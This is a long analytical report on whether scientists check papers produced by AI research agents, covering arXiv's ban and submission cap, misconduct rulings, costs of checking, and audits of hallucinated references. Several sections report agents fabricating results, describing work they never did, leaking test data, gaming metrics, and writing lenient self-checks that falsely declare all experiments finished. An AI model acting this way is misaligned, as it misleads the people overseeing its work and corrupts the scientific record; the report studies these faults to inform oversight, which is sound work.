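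But scientists can easily repeat Batlogg's mistake by questioning the agent without looking at its files. An agent's assurance that the analysis is sound, like the verification documents Claude wrote for Schwartz, is about as useful as Schön's answers were, unless the scientist checks it against the original output.

Trust should also be less of an obstacle to checking an agent's work. Schatten and Hwang met almost monthly in 2004 and exchanged emails or calls almost daily, so suspecting fraud would have meant suspecting a close colleague. Scientists don't need to presume that an agent is honest, and published tests give them good reason to expect errors. They might still come to trust an agent after several good papers, as they would a colleague.

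Someone who alone signs a paper produced by an AI agent would also find it harder to share the responsibility. Beasley and colleagues excused most of Schön's coauthors because they had contributed only particular parts of the work, and Bell Labs had a human culprit to fire. The lone signer would be both the senior author and the only author, so by the committee's criteria of seniority and participation, the duty to check would fall on them more heavily than it did on Batlogg.

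Errors in most papers are also more likely to go undetected than those in these three cases. All three frauds or suspected frauds involved spectacular claims, which attracted many critics. Laboratories spent months trying to reproduce Schön's results, and doctors around the world had an urgent reason to read Mehra's. Few papers, whether by humans or agents, get that much scrutiny, so if the signer doesn't check, quite possibly nobody else will.

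## What a scientist risks by signing unchecked AI output

The argument's fourth premise is that a supervising scientist loses about as much as a human coauthor would if an AI agent's paper proves false. The studies of citations and careers are too old to test this. The best evidence comes from the penalties that publishers and other institutions have announced, and from what happened to people who signed AI output without checking it. Nearly all of this evidence concerns invented references and leftover chatbot text rather than false results.

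### Authors answer for everything

COPE and the major publishers have much the same rule as the ICMJE: an AI system cannot be an author, and the human authors are responsible for everything it contributed. The server arXiv, where most physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, has a similar rule. Its code of conduct, as quoted in Research Information, makes each author fully responsible for a paper's contents "irrespective of how the contents were generated".

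Resnik and colleagues argue that scientists who use research agents should oversee them carefully, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions about the work from other scientists and the public. The duty to oversee goes further than the ICMJE's accountability, which mostly begins after someone raises a question. But they leave a general obligation to monitor and audit agents, the duty closest to checking, for future research.

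A duty puts a signer at more risk only if somebody enforces it. Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, complained in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) that science has many rules but few ways to enforce them. She made the complaint while welcoming a new arXiv penalty, the clearest attempt so far to change this.

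### arXiv's one-year ban

Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced the penalty on X in mid-May 2026. According to 404 Media, it applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model had generated. arXiv then bans them for a year, and afterwards posts their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them.

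Dietterich's examples of such evidence were hallucinated references and chatbot remarks left in the text, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note telling the author to fill in a table with the real numbers from their experiments. He reasoned that if the authors clearly did not check the output, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

According to The Next Web, a moderator has to find the evidence, a section chair has to confirm it, and the author can appeal. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv also uses an algorithm to find suspect papers and that readers can file complaints about papers already online.

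Dietterich's wording suggested that banned authors could never again post a paper before peer review, which is the main reason to use arXiv. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described milder terms to CERN Courier in July. An author can ask for reinstatement after the year. Depending on the reason for the ban, arXiv may then ask for peer-reviewed work, but it usually lifts that restriction after three such papers.

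arXiv typically holds all coauthors jointly responsible, so the ban is a spillover penalty by design. A coauthor who never touched the references can lose a year too. This doesn't apply to people who never agreed to be listed, and Sigurðsson says arXiv would generally report whoever added them to their institution. Nor would arXiv suspend a whole collaboration of thousands. It would leave the collaboration to find and punish the member who posted the paper, though it might also suspend that person itself.

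The ban fits the argument better than lost citations do in one respect, because it applies equally to a famous professor and an unknown student, while Jin and colleagues found that readers tend to spare eminent coauthors. How much a ban harms a scientist depends on their field. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that in computer science and AI, having a complete paper on arXiv can itself bring status. A medical researcher who seldom posts there would hardly notice a ban.

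### How likely a ban is

Richardson also doubts that arXiv can enforce the rule. He expects authors to post thousands of manuscripts with hallucinated references every year, and staff would have to judge each case and handle the appeals. If arXiv punishes only a few of the authors it catches, he argues, the others have little reason to start checking. He is saying that p in the checking condition, the chance of being blamed for a missed error, may be too low.

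arXiv does not appear to have published a count of its bans. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), relaying a report in *Nature*, mentions that arXiv banned a group of authors in May but gives no number, and this may only refer to the announcement of the rule.

Other figures suggest that p is low. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of 111 million references, concludes that preprint moderation and journals catch only a fraction of the invented ones. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a *Lancet* study by Maxim Topaz and colleagues that found invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers. When the study came out, journals had corrected or retracted only 1.6% of these, or about 45 papers, though some of the others were too recent for journals to have had much time to act.

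However, even a small chance of a ban can make it worthwhile to check references, because checking them is so easy. Suppose an agent leaves a hallucinated reference in 5% of its papers. Looking up every reference takes the signer an hour and finds 95% of the fakes, and fixing one takes half an hour. If the signer would lose 500 hours of work to a ban, the check is worthwhile when a fake left in the paper has more than about a 4% chance of leading to one. In the earlier example, the chance of blame for a false result had to exceed 12% before a 20-hour check was worthwhile.

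Software strengthens the case for checking references. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, lists many services, some of them free, that compare a reference list with databases of real papers. If one of them cut the check to five minutes without making it less reliable, the break-even chance would fall to about 0.5%. A purely selfish signer should then check the references even if arXiv acted as rarely as the journals in the *Lancet* study. The break-even chance is based on invented figures, but Richardson's objection seems less serious for references than for errors that take days to find.

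### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each person to two new submissions per calendar month and three under consideration at once. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last figure also meant almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Most of the moderators are volunteers. There are nearly 300 of them, according to 澎湃新闻, and they handle about 1,000 papers a day, with nearly 4,000 more waiting in October. Dietterich blames a fairly small group of authors, who he says submit many low-quality papers and delay everybody else's, in a statement quoted by Gault (2026).

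The cap doesn't punish anyone for failing to check, but it could still affect whether they do. In the earlier example, checking stopped being worthwhile at about 13 papers. Someone who used arXiv's full quota for a year would sign 24. With the same numbers, they would lose 773 hours on average by checking none of them and 965 by checking all of them. The cap would have to be about half as high to make checking worthwhile.

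The limit is also easy for coauthors to avoid because it applies only to the person submitting. The physicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different members submit their papers. A scientist working alone with an agent can't do this, so the cap restricts the scientists this argument is about more than most. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in the cap's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

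Some scientists think the cap punishes the wrong people. Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteers' spare time now determines how much science gets posted, even though someone whose agents run analyses overnight may have a new result every few days. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit. A scientist who checked every paper thoroughly would have to wait as long as one who checked nothing.

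### Conferences, journals and funders

Machine-learning conferences have been slower than arXiv to punish researchers. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the AI-detection company GPTZero had found fabricated citations in papers that NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had already accepted and presented. Under long-standing academic norms, a single fabricated citation is in principle grounds for rejection, but the organisers held that such references do not necessarily invalidate a paper.

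A post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), criticised this response for tempting authors to keep relying on language models for facts. The post argues that machine-learning researchers know what errors the models make, so those who don't set aside time to check presumably don't consider accuracy a priority.

Another leading conference, ICLR, hired GPTZero to look for fabricated citations in future submissions. A rejected paper is a much smaller loss than a one-year ban, since the authors can fix the references and submit elsewhere. But if the conference screens every submission, the chance of being caught could be high. The expected loss from submitting carelessly might therefore be similar under the two penalties.

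Several journals have retracted papers over references alone. Grove (2026) reports in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* that the British Educational Research Association removed 19 papers in May 2026. Tay mentions a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because the publisher could not verify 25 of the 46 references, and an article in which 12 of the 14 references reportedly did not exist.

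In some countries, a retraction now has further consequences, whatever caused it. India's main research funder will soon require applicants to declare and explain any retractions from the past five years. Institutions with many retractions will lose marks in the country's official university ranking. Vietnam has begun requiring organisations to adopt rules against misconduct, and it recommends that they reclaim funding and exclude offenders from future projects.

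Sholto David, who finds manipulated images in published papers, told Grove that penalising institutions could discourage them from retracting their own bad research. In that case, the penalties would raise the loss L but lower p. Achal Agrawal, who lobbied for the Indian funder's rule, accepts that such punishments may sometimes be unfair but thinks they are necessary as long as institutions reward quantity.

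### What happened to people who signed

A University of Hong Kong case comes closest to the human spillover penalty. In autumn 2025, a Springer Nature journal published a paper on four decades of fertility in Hong Kong. The first author was a doctoral student, and the corresponding author was Professor Paul Yip. The journal retracted the paper about two months later because AI had invented some of the references.

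According to 李 and 梅, the university told the media that Yip had stepped down as an associate dean and given up his duties in research administration. He had also asked the journal to retract the paper. The university said it would deal with the student under its disciplinary procedures. If it was the student who used the AI, then Yip lost those posts because of a junior colleague's unchecked work. Batlogg and Mehra seem to have faced no formal penalty.

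Iftach Shaked of Ariel University and Dan Frenkel of Tel Aviv University seem to have lost less when *PNAS*, a leading American journal, retracted their commentary in July 2026, nine months after publishing it. The commentary contained no experimental data, so it had no findings that could be false. Shaked and Frenkel had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of database identifiers into formatted references, and did not check the result. Most of the dozen or so references could not be traced. They had also used AI to generate a figure, which *PNAS* forbids unless the software is the subject of the research.

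Some signers have almost nothing to lose. In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper by an American high-school student who had used AI to find and understand sources and had not verified the references. The journal also found evidence of manipulated peer review. A student with no earlier papers has no citations to lose and no established scientific career to put at risk.

An accusation can harm a scientist even if it fails. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, published a popular book, *The AI Paradox*, in February 2026. Someone complained to Sweden's national committee on research misconduct, pointing to six references to nonexistent works and to chapters supposedly written by an AI. In an agency story carried by PCH24.pl, *Szwecja ma swoją Mróz-Gorgoń* (2026), she said that LaTeX, a typesetting program, had garbled the references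 during conversion, and that she had used chatbots only to polish her English, in at most 10% of the text.

Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert* (2026) reports that the committee dismissed the case. By then, Swedish and Polish media had covered the accusation, and the complainant had argued that someone in the accused expert's position should have been especially careful. An AI expert probably has more reputation at stake than most scientists. That may encourage experts to check AI output, but it also means their reputations can suffer when they have done nothing a committee would punish.

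### When failing to check is misconduct

Denmark's national board on research misconduct has ruled both for and against researchers in cases involving AI. In May 2025, it found Hans Bonde, then a professor at the University of Copenhagen, guilty of misconduct for a manuscript whose introduction contained ten fictitious passages and references, including a work by a "John Doe". The decision was unanimous and was the board's first misconduct finding in a case involving AI, according to OECD's *Danish Professor Found Guilty of Scientific Misconduct for Using AI-Generated Fake Sources* (2026). The journal's editor had noticed the problem and Bonde had withdrawn the manuscript, so it was never published. Bonde disputes the ruling and has asked the board to reopen the case.

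University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?* explains that a false statement is misconduct under Danish law only if the researcher fabricated something of material importance to the research, intentionally or through gross negligence. In Bonde's case, the board gave weight to the number of fictitious items and to his experience. According to a legal opinion he commissioned, background references don't count as data, so inventing them isn't fabrication. Thomas Riis, a law professor at the same university, disagrees because the law's preparatory documents call for a broad reading of "data".

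Three months earlier, the board had cleared a group of researchers whose grant application also contained AI-generated references. It agreed that the references were fabricated but found neither intent nor gross negligence, partly because the researchers had not written the sections containing them and had followed their institution's guidelines for reviewing the application.

A supervising scientist might try the same defence, since they did not write the agent's paper either. It would be weaker, because the cleared researchers had followed a review procedure, whereas a scientist who approves a paper without checking it has no real review to cite. Riis compares AI output to a reference supplied by a colleague, which a researcher still has to look up before using.

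In the United States, a scientist who signs AI output without checking it could be guilty of misconduct through recklessness. The federal rules for publicly funded health research count fabrication as misconduct if the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A revision that took effect in 2025 defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

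This definition seems to fit a scientist who signs an agent's paper without opening the files. Published tests have shown that agents often make up results, so the risk is known. Hwang had no public record of fabrication when Schatten failed to check his work, and the Pittsburgh panel classed that failure as less serious than misconduct. A scientist who fails to check an agent's work today could be in more trouble than Schatten was.

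But a finding of misconduct also requires a significant departure from accepted practice, so a scientist who signs unchecked AI output in a field where few people check it could avoid that finding, much as Schön's coauthors did. The Office of Research Integrity does not appear to have applied the new definition to a paper written by an AI agent yet.

Scientists disagree about how serious it is to include hallucinated references in a paper. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, told Grove that repeated hallucinated references could be misconduct if they show "intentionality or recklessness". Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compares a single hallucinated reference to driving 3 mph over the speed limit. He thinks it should lower people's opinion of the author, but he also says that papers pass between coauthors many times and mistakes happen. When he said so on X, other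 academics called him a fraud, and one threatened to complain to his employer. Hostility like this could deter some people more than a formal penalty would.

### Penalties for visible traces

All of these penalties depend on something a reader can see in the text, whereas a human coauthor usually loses citations because a result was wrong or somebody invented the data. Dietterich's example of the unfinished table shows the difference. The authors can be banned if an agent makes up the numbers and leaves a note saying they are illustrative, but without the note arXiv has no incontrovertible evidence. The Next Web points out that the rule will not catch plausible false claims or fabricated data.

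A signer can therefore remove most of the risk of a ban without opening the data, by looking up the references and reading the text for stray remarks. Software can do much of that. Schwartz could have done both with Claude's early draft and still have signed a paper with a smoothed curve and the wrong formula. The threat of an arXiv ban gives scientists a good reason to check their references but almost no reason to examine the agent's logs.

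Sanders would reply that the references are a useful test of everything else. He asks how anyone can trust authors to have scrutinised their data if they can't be bothered to check something so easy. A fake reference is reasonable evidence that they didn't. But a clean reference list is much weaker evidence that they did, especially once authors know that arXiv and journals look for fakes, because anyone can run the list through a checker and ignore the rest.

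Better tools will weaken the test further. Tay checked 100 references from two AI search services built for academic work and found that all were real publications, though some had minor errors such as a wrong year. These services retrieve papers from a database and use ordinary code to confirm that each citation matches one of them. A real paper may still not support the claim it is cited for, which is harder to detect. Miller predicts that hallucinated references will disappear within a few years or even months. If he is right, today's penalties will apply to few people, even if agents still misreport their experiments.

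### No known penalty for an agent's false finding

As of December 2026, no institution seems to have publicly penalised a scientist for a false finding produced by a research agent. Bonde's case involved invented text and sources in an introduction, and the *PNAS* figure was an illustration in a commentary. Neither involved an experiment that an agent ran or reported running.

This doesn't show that the risk is zero, because agents have only recently become able to write whole papers. If journals take as long to retract those papers as they took to retract Pruitt's, many retractions of work from 2026 will not come until the 2030s. A few cases may also have already happened without anyone recognising them, because a scientist who never disclosed using an agent can report its fabrication as an ordinary error.

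The chance of discovery may well be lower for papers by AI agents than the rough estimate of 10% or less for papers in general. Submissions to arXiv have doubled in two years, but the number of people able to scrutinise them surely hasn't. Critics will therefore give the average paper less attention, unless they also use AI to read more papers.

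## What it takes to check an agent's paper

Checking an agent's paper can take a scientist anywhere from five minutes to several months. The argument's last premise is that checking can find an agent's errors, which depends on the error and on how thoroughly the scientist is willing to check. Anyone can look up the references in an hour, but doing so reveals little about the data. Independently repeating the whole experiment can expose most false results, but it may cost more than the paper did.

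### What goes wrong

Lee and colleagues made the most detailed count of faults when they tested nine agents in the summer of 2026. Of the agents' 135 papers, 90 described a method that didn't match the code, 85 gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records, and 68 reported work the agent had not done. Only two included a result the agent had typed into the program instead of calculating.

In 23 papers, the agent had used held-out data while developing its method. Machine-learning researchers hold out some data as a test set so they can try the finished method on examples it has never seen. If the method has already learned from those examples, a problem called leakage, its score will be too high.

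An agent can also run many versions of an experiment and report only the best. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two older systems for this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They gave one system, The AI Scientist v2, five candidate projects and asked which to take forward. They then swapped the test scores so that the project with the worst training results had the best test score. The system picked that project 49% of the time after the swap and never before it. When a system uses a score to choose which result to report, the chosen score is partly luck, so it overstates how good the method is.

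Finally, an agent can game its metric, raising its score without getting better at the task. *ScientistOne* (2026), which describes an audit for finished papers, gives two examples: the agent can figure out how the scoring program works, or it can store the answers to known test cases in the code.

These faults are much more common in some agents' papers than in others'. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 117 computer science papers and compared each paper with the agent's files. The two disagreed for 5% of papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% by Anthropic's Claude Code and 77% by Moonshot's Kimi Code. All three agents ran on models from early 2026. Systems from the year before were worse. *MLR-Bench* (2025) found that both systems it examined invented results in more than half of ten tasks.

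The newest model in Lee and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra, had no papers with contradictory numbers or mismatched code, and only one that reported work it hadn't done. The model was judging its own papers, but the trend toward fewer errors is probably real. A lower error rate also makes each check less likely to find anything, so signers have less reason to check.

### References and text

The easiest check is to look up the references. Zhang and colleagues found fake or badly wrong references in 8% of Codex's papers, 36% of Claude Code's and 72% of Kimi Code's. Software can catch most of these in minutes. To catch real references with false descriptions, the *ScientistOne* audit uses a language model to compare the whole entry with the database record.

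These figures somewhat support Sanders's view that a paper's references are a test of the rest of it, since the agents with more fake references also had more false results. But they cover only three agents, and they don't show that papers without fake references have sounder data than other papers by the same agent.

Reading the text takes a few hours and can reveal a good deal about the science. Lee and colleagues asked the scientists who had proposed the follow-up studies to read some of the agents' papers. The scientists made 41 separate points about whether the papers had met their goals, and the automated judge, which could also see the files, agreed with all of them. A reader can also notice when the abstract and the tables give different numbers. Another quick check is to read the agent's reviews of its own work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by the team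 behind Kirgis and colleagues' study, reports that the agents had raised many of the problems in these reviews before the experts found them. The agents had responded mainly by adding caveats.

Reading only the paper is a poor way to find leakage or selective reporting. Luo and colleagues tested this on 200 projects for each of four faults, half of which had the fault. An AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well. The table shows how often it caught a fault and how often it wrongly flagged a sound project.

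| Fault | Caught from the paper | False alarms from the paper | Caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Best result picked from many | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Badly chosen benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor flagged sound projects almost as often as faulty ones, so its verdicts were nearly useless. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a small model even in 2025, and a better one would surely do better with the logs and code. It might not do much better with the paper alone, because the paper often leaves out the necessary information. If an agent tried 20 versions and wrote about one, no reader can see the other 19. The exact rates are somewhat artificial, since the researchers planted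 the leakage and some of the other faults.

Zhang and colleagues saw the same problem with an automated reviewer that reads only manuscripts. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to ICLR (5.42). When AI reviewers could also see the code and logs, the three agents' average scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. After people inspected everything, the researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

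### Running and reading the code

Rerunning the agent's code takes a lot of computing but little of the signer's time. The agents in Lee and colleagues' test worked for about 14 hours per paper, and a rerun should be quicker because the code already exists. It should also be easier than rerunning a human colleague's code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an attempt to replicate 18 published studies on language models, in which none of those with working code could be fully reproduced. An agent's files usually still include the software and settings it used.

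Rerunning the code exposes reported numbers that it never produced, but can miss most other faults. Code that leaks test data will leak it again, and code that games a metric will get the same inflated score. A lucky result will also repeat if the agent saved the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

To find these faults, someone has to read the code. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test data, so no honest method could be expected to score much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported perfect scores in three of 20 runs without having looked at the answers. It had often used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset, and its papers did not always mention this. A signer could discover the substitution by checking which file the program loads.

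Comparing the code with the methods section also catches the fault that Lee and colleagues counted most often. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe one paper whose physical model included a term that the final simulation never applied. A signer has to understand both the physics and the code to notice this, and many supervising scientists may not understand both.

An AI auditor can do some of this reading, but somebody has to deal with its false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested one on scientific code and examined 20 cases in which it had objected to code that passed the tests. Some objections pointed to real differences between the code and the instructions, while others came from contradictions in the instructions. The researchers did not establish which objections identified real defects.

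Signers who run an agent several times and keep the best result should be especially careful. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that runs that had broken the rules were overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones, so it recommends auditing the runs before ranking them.

### Reading the logs

The logs are often the only place to learn how many versions an agent tried, or that it never ran an experiment, but they are very long. Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs behind two papers, though they were studying how the agents worked as well as looking for errors.

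Tracing each reported number to its source takes less time. The 99 papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran through their software contained 14,577 numbers with at least two significant digits, or about 147 per paper. A signer who spent two minutes on each number would need about five hours per paper.

A simple search of the agent's files for each number accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers in these papers, because most of them are real values from the wrong place. One agent reported that its method multiplied a certain kind of quantum operation by 1.57. The value 1.57 did appear in its files, but as the number of seconds a step had taken.

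Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the results file. It approved only 7 of 53 unsupported numbers, but it also rejected about half of the sound ones. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, approved 95% of the sound numbers and 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. Of the 52 numbers that both approved, 51 were sound. A signer could safely skip the numbers that both approve, but these would probably be less than a quarter of the numbers in a typical paper.

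People make mistakes at this too. One of the researchers labeled 20 numbers a second time without seeing the first labels, and gave five of them a different label. All five changes were toward misattribution. A careful signer with the right files open could easily approve some numbers that belong to a different experiment.

The agent's comments in the logs are unreliable. Lee and colleagues describe how Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments, left four of them out of its schedule, and then wrote a program to confirm that everything was finished. The program checked the runs against the incomplete schedule and reported that all 41 were done. The researchers found similarly lenient checks in 58 of the 64 logs they read.

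Agents also misjudge their results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined logged attempts to train a small language model faster. Only 16% of the results that agents read as improvements had beaten the best result so far, but later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements. In a chip-design task, the figures were 29% and 52%. A signer who reads only the agent's notes would see the false improvements reported as real ones.

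Human experts with full access to the files find many faults but probably miss others. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that wrote 166 papers on AI. Fifty-five volunteers reviewed 140 of them and had to check each paper against its code, logs and raw output. They reported integrity violations in 39 papers, or 28%. The papers had two reviews each on average, so the 39 papers should have received about 78 reports of violations if reviewers always agreed, but they received 47. Some reviewers may have seen the same fault and judged it less serious, but others probably didn't see it.

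Reviewers also reported violations in 43.5% of the reviews that gave the lowest rating and only 2% of those that gave the highest. Weak papers may contain more violations, but reviewers may also search less thoroughly when they like a paper. A signer who is pleased with an agent's draft could also check it less thoroughly.

### Repeating the experiment

Even with accurate records, somebody has to repeat an experiment, often many times, to check whether its result was luck. In the task used by *Identical Runs, Different Results*, it would take about 21 runs of each version to detect the benefit of upgrading the underlying model, and 39 to 113 to tell the agents apart. The agents' gains also shrank by two-thirds when their solutions, tuned on one year's data, were tested on data from a later year.

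Outside computing, repeating a study may take as long as the original did. To repeat a trial that followed patients for two years, the signer would have to find new patients and follow them for another two years. The studies of agents' papers cover almost no work of this kind. Lee and colleagues chose problems that an agent could solve with code alone, so the catch rates above may not apply to laboratory work.

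Logs are also less informative about laboratory experiments, because they record what an instrument measured, not whether the sample was the right one. A complete log of the DNA tests on Hwang's duplicate samples would have shown a perfect match.

Agents have also made checking more expensive relative to the work being checked. A human colleague might spend a year on a study that a coauthor could check in a week. The FARS papers cost about $1,120 each, and Zhang and colleagues' agents wrote papers for about $9 each. An hour or two of a scientist's time costs more than $9, so even looking up the references may cost more than having one of those agents write another paper.

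### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has an important exception, which is that a program can check every logical step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Aarhus University describes AI systems that write proofs this way, as well as systems that write them in ordinary language, which human experts must check.

In December 2026, Google DeepMind posted two number theory papers totaling 261 pages. A team of agents called Cogentic, running on an internal version of Gemini 4, wrote the main theorems and their proofs in Lean. According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), the only human collaborator was Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and a visiting researcher at DeepMind.

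The longer paper proves a case of a conjecture that Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made in 1984. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems, and the class group measures how badly. The conjecture predicts how many elements of the class group give the identity when raised to the fifth power. The paper proves that this number averages exactly 2 across the number systems called imaginary quadratic fields.

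A human referee might need months to check an argument of this length. With the Lean version, the signer can leave the logic to the computer but still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. For example, the statement has to cover all imaginary quadratic fields and take the average in the right order as the fields get larger. If it depended on an assumption that can never hold, Lean could accept a valid proof of a worthless theorem, because anything follows from such an assumption.

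The signer also has to check what the proof assumes. Lean lets an author add axioms, which it accepts without proof, so an agent could in principle assume the hard part. 新智元 reports that Cogentic added none, and the signer can check this by having Lean list the axioms behind each theorem. The signer must then read everything outside the formal proof, such as the references and any remarks about why the result matters. All this would probably take a number theorist who knows Lean a few days.

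Anyone with the Lean files can repeat the computer's part of the check. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that DeepMind had not published the files when the papers came out, so for now they are more useful to the people who signed the papers than to readers.

Many proofs by AI still need human checking. An OpenAI model's disproof of a famous Paul Erdős conjecture about distances between points was written in ordinary language, and no program checked each step, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. A 2026 feature in *Nature* reports that only a limited range of mathematics can be written in Lean so far. Proof checkers also can't help with most other sciences, because a formal proof can't show, for example, that a patient existed.

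### Which checks are worth a signer's time

The checking condition gives a rough estimate of how long a self-interested signer would spend checking a paper. In the earlier example, a paper has a 30% chance of a serious error, a repair takes 10 hours, and being blamed is as bad as losing 1,000 hours. If the chance of blame is 10%, the signer would spend up to 27 hours on a check that caught every error, and up to 21 hours on one that caught 78%, as Luo and colleagues' auditor did with logs and code.

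That is enough time to look up the references, run an AI auditor on the files and follow up what it flags. Lee and colleagues' automated judge took less than half an hour per paper. But the signer should expect many false alarms. With a 30% error rate, nearly half the papers flagged by Luo and colleagues' auditor would not have the faults it was looking for. Kirgis and colleagues' team spent 50 hours per paper reading logs, which the signer would not do. Even if that caught every error, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of blame exceeded about 18%.

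As with arXiv's ban, signers are most likely to be blamed for faults that outsiders can see. Critics usually have the paper and sometimes the code, but rarely the logs, so they can hardly ever prove that an agent picked its best result from many. The signer could often discover this by reading the logs, but a signer who cares only about the penalty has little reason to read them unless critics can too.

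Even a signer who took every reasonable step would miss some faults. Luo and colleagues warn that their method may fail when a fault leaves no trace in the logs. Mislabeled samples and flaws in data that somebody else collected leave no such trace. Other faults are visible only to someone with the right expertise. Even Schwartz, an expert in the subject, needed hours to find Claude's wrong formula. A signer from a neighbouring field might have read the same formula, found that the code matched it, and signed.

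## How often signed papers go out unchecked

According to the argument, supervising scientists will check the papers that agents produce for them. A published paper doesn't show whether anyone checked the data, so researchers have counted hallucinated references, which almost any check should catch. Anyone can look up a reference in a minute or two, so if a fake one appears in print, probably no author looked it up.

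### Checks that miss a fake

Some authors check their references and still miss a fake one. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, described his own case to 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked every reference because he knew that chatbots invent sources. After several rounds of revision, the journal's editor questioned a reference that the chatbot had added, which cited a paper that didn't exist.

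An author can also miss a fake citation by checking it in the wrong place. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found a Google Scholar entry for a 2024 conference paper that doesn't exist. It was listed because other papers had cited it. An author who searched for the title there would have found the entry and assumed the paper was real.

A fake reference in a published paper is good evidence that no author opened the cited paper, and slightly weaker evidence that no author checked the references at all.

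### Counting the fakes

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, audited about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in every 2,828 contained at least one. By 2025 it was one in every 458, and during the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in every 277. In the worst example Topaz gave 林, a surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references his team checked were fake. Review articles contained about 57% more fake references than other papers, partly because their reference lists are longer.

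The true rates are probably higher. The audit covered only references with a PubMed identification number and left out the other 23%, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. A paper that doesn't exist has no number of its own, so many of the fake references were probably among those left out.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin and colleagues checked 111 million references with a method that doesn't depend on these numbers. They searched databases and Google Scholar for each title and counted the ones they couldn't find. Some real references are always hard to find, because of garbled formatting or obscure sources, so they subtracted the rate of missing references from before language models were widely used and treated the rest as hallucinated. By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in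 the biomedical archive PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives they studied gained about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025.

The share of papers with at least one such reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the archive. Even the smallest rise is about nine times the rate Topaz and colleagues found for 2025. Some of the rise could come from real but obscure work, if authors now cite more of it than they used to. The true rate for biomedicine may well lie between the two estimates.

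Other audits cover computer science conferences. *GhostCite* examined eight conferences on AI and security, and Sakai and colleagues examined three on language technology. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked accepted papers from four conferences and gave a combined figure for two of them, NeurIPS and USENIX Security.

| Audit | What counts as a fake | Share of papers affected |
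|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | No work with that title exists | 0.04% in 2023, 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 |
| *GhostCite* | The title is badly wrong or untraceable | 0.89% on average in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | No such work exists, or at least two key details are wrong | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | No such work exists, or the author list is badly wrong (papers with two or more) | About 5% in 2025 |

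AI did not cause all of these errors. In the *GhostCite* data, the rate was already between 0.76% and 0.98% in every year from 2020 to 2024, and ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Sixteen papers cited a well-known article under the wrong title, apparently because a conference website's own citation button supplied it. The 2025 rate was about twice the earlier level, but the earlier level suggests that some authors were publishing references they had not checked before a chatbot could write them.

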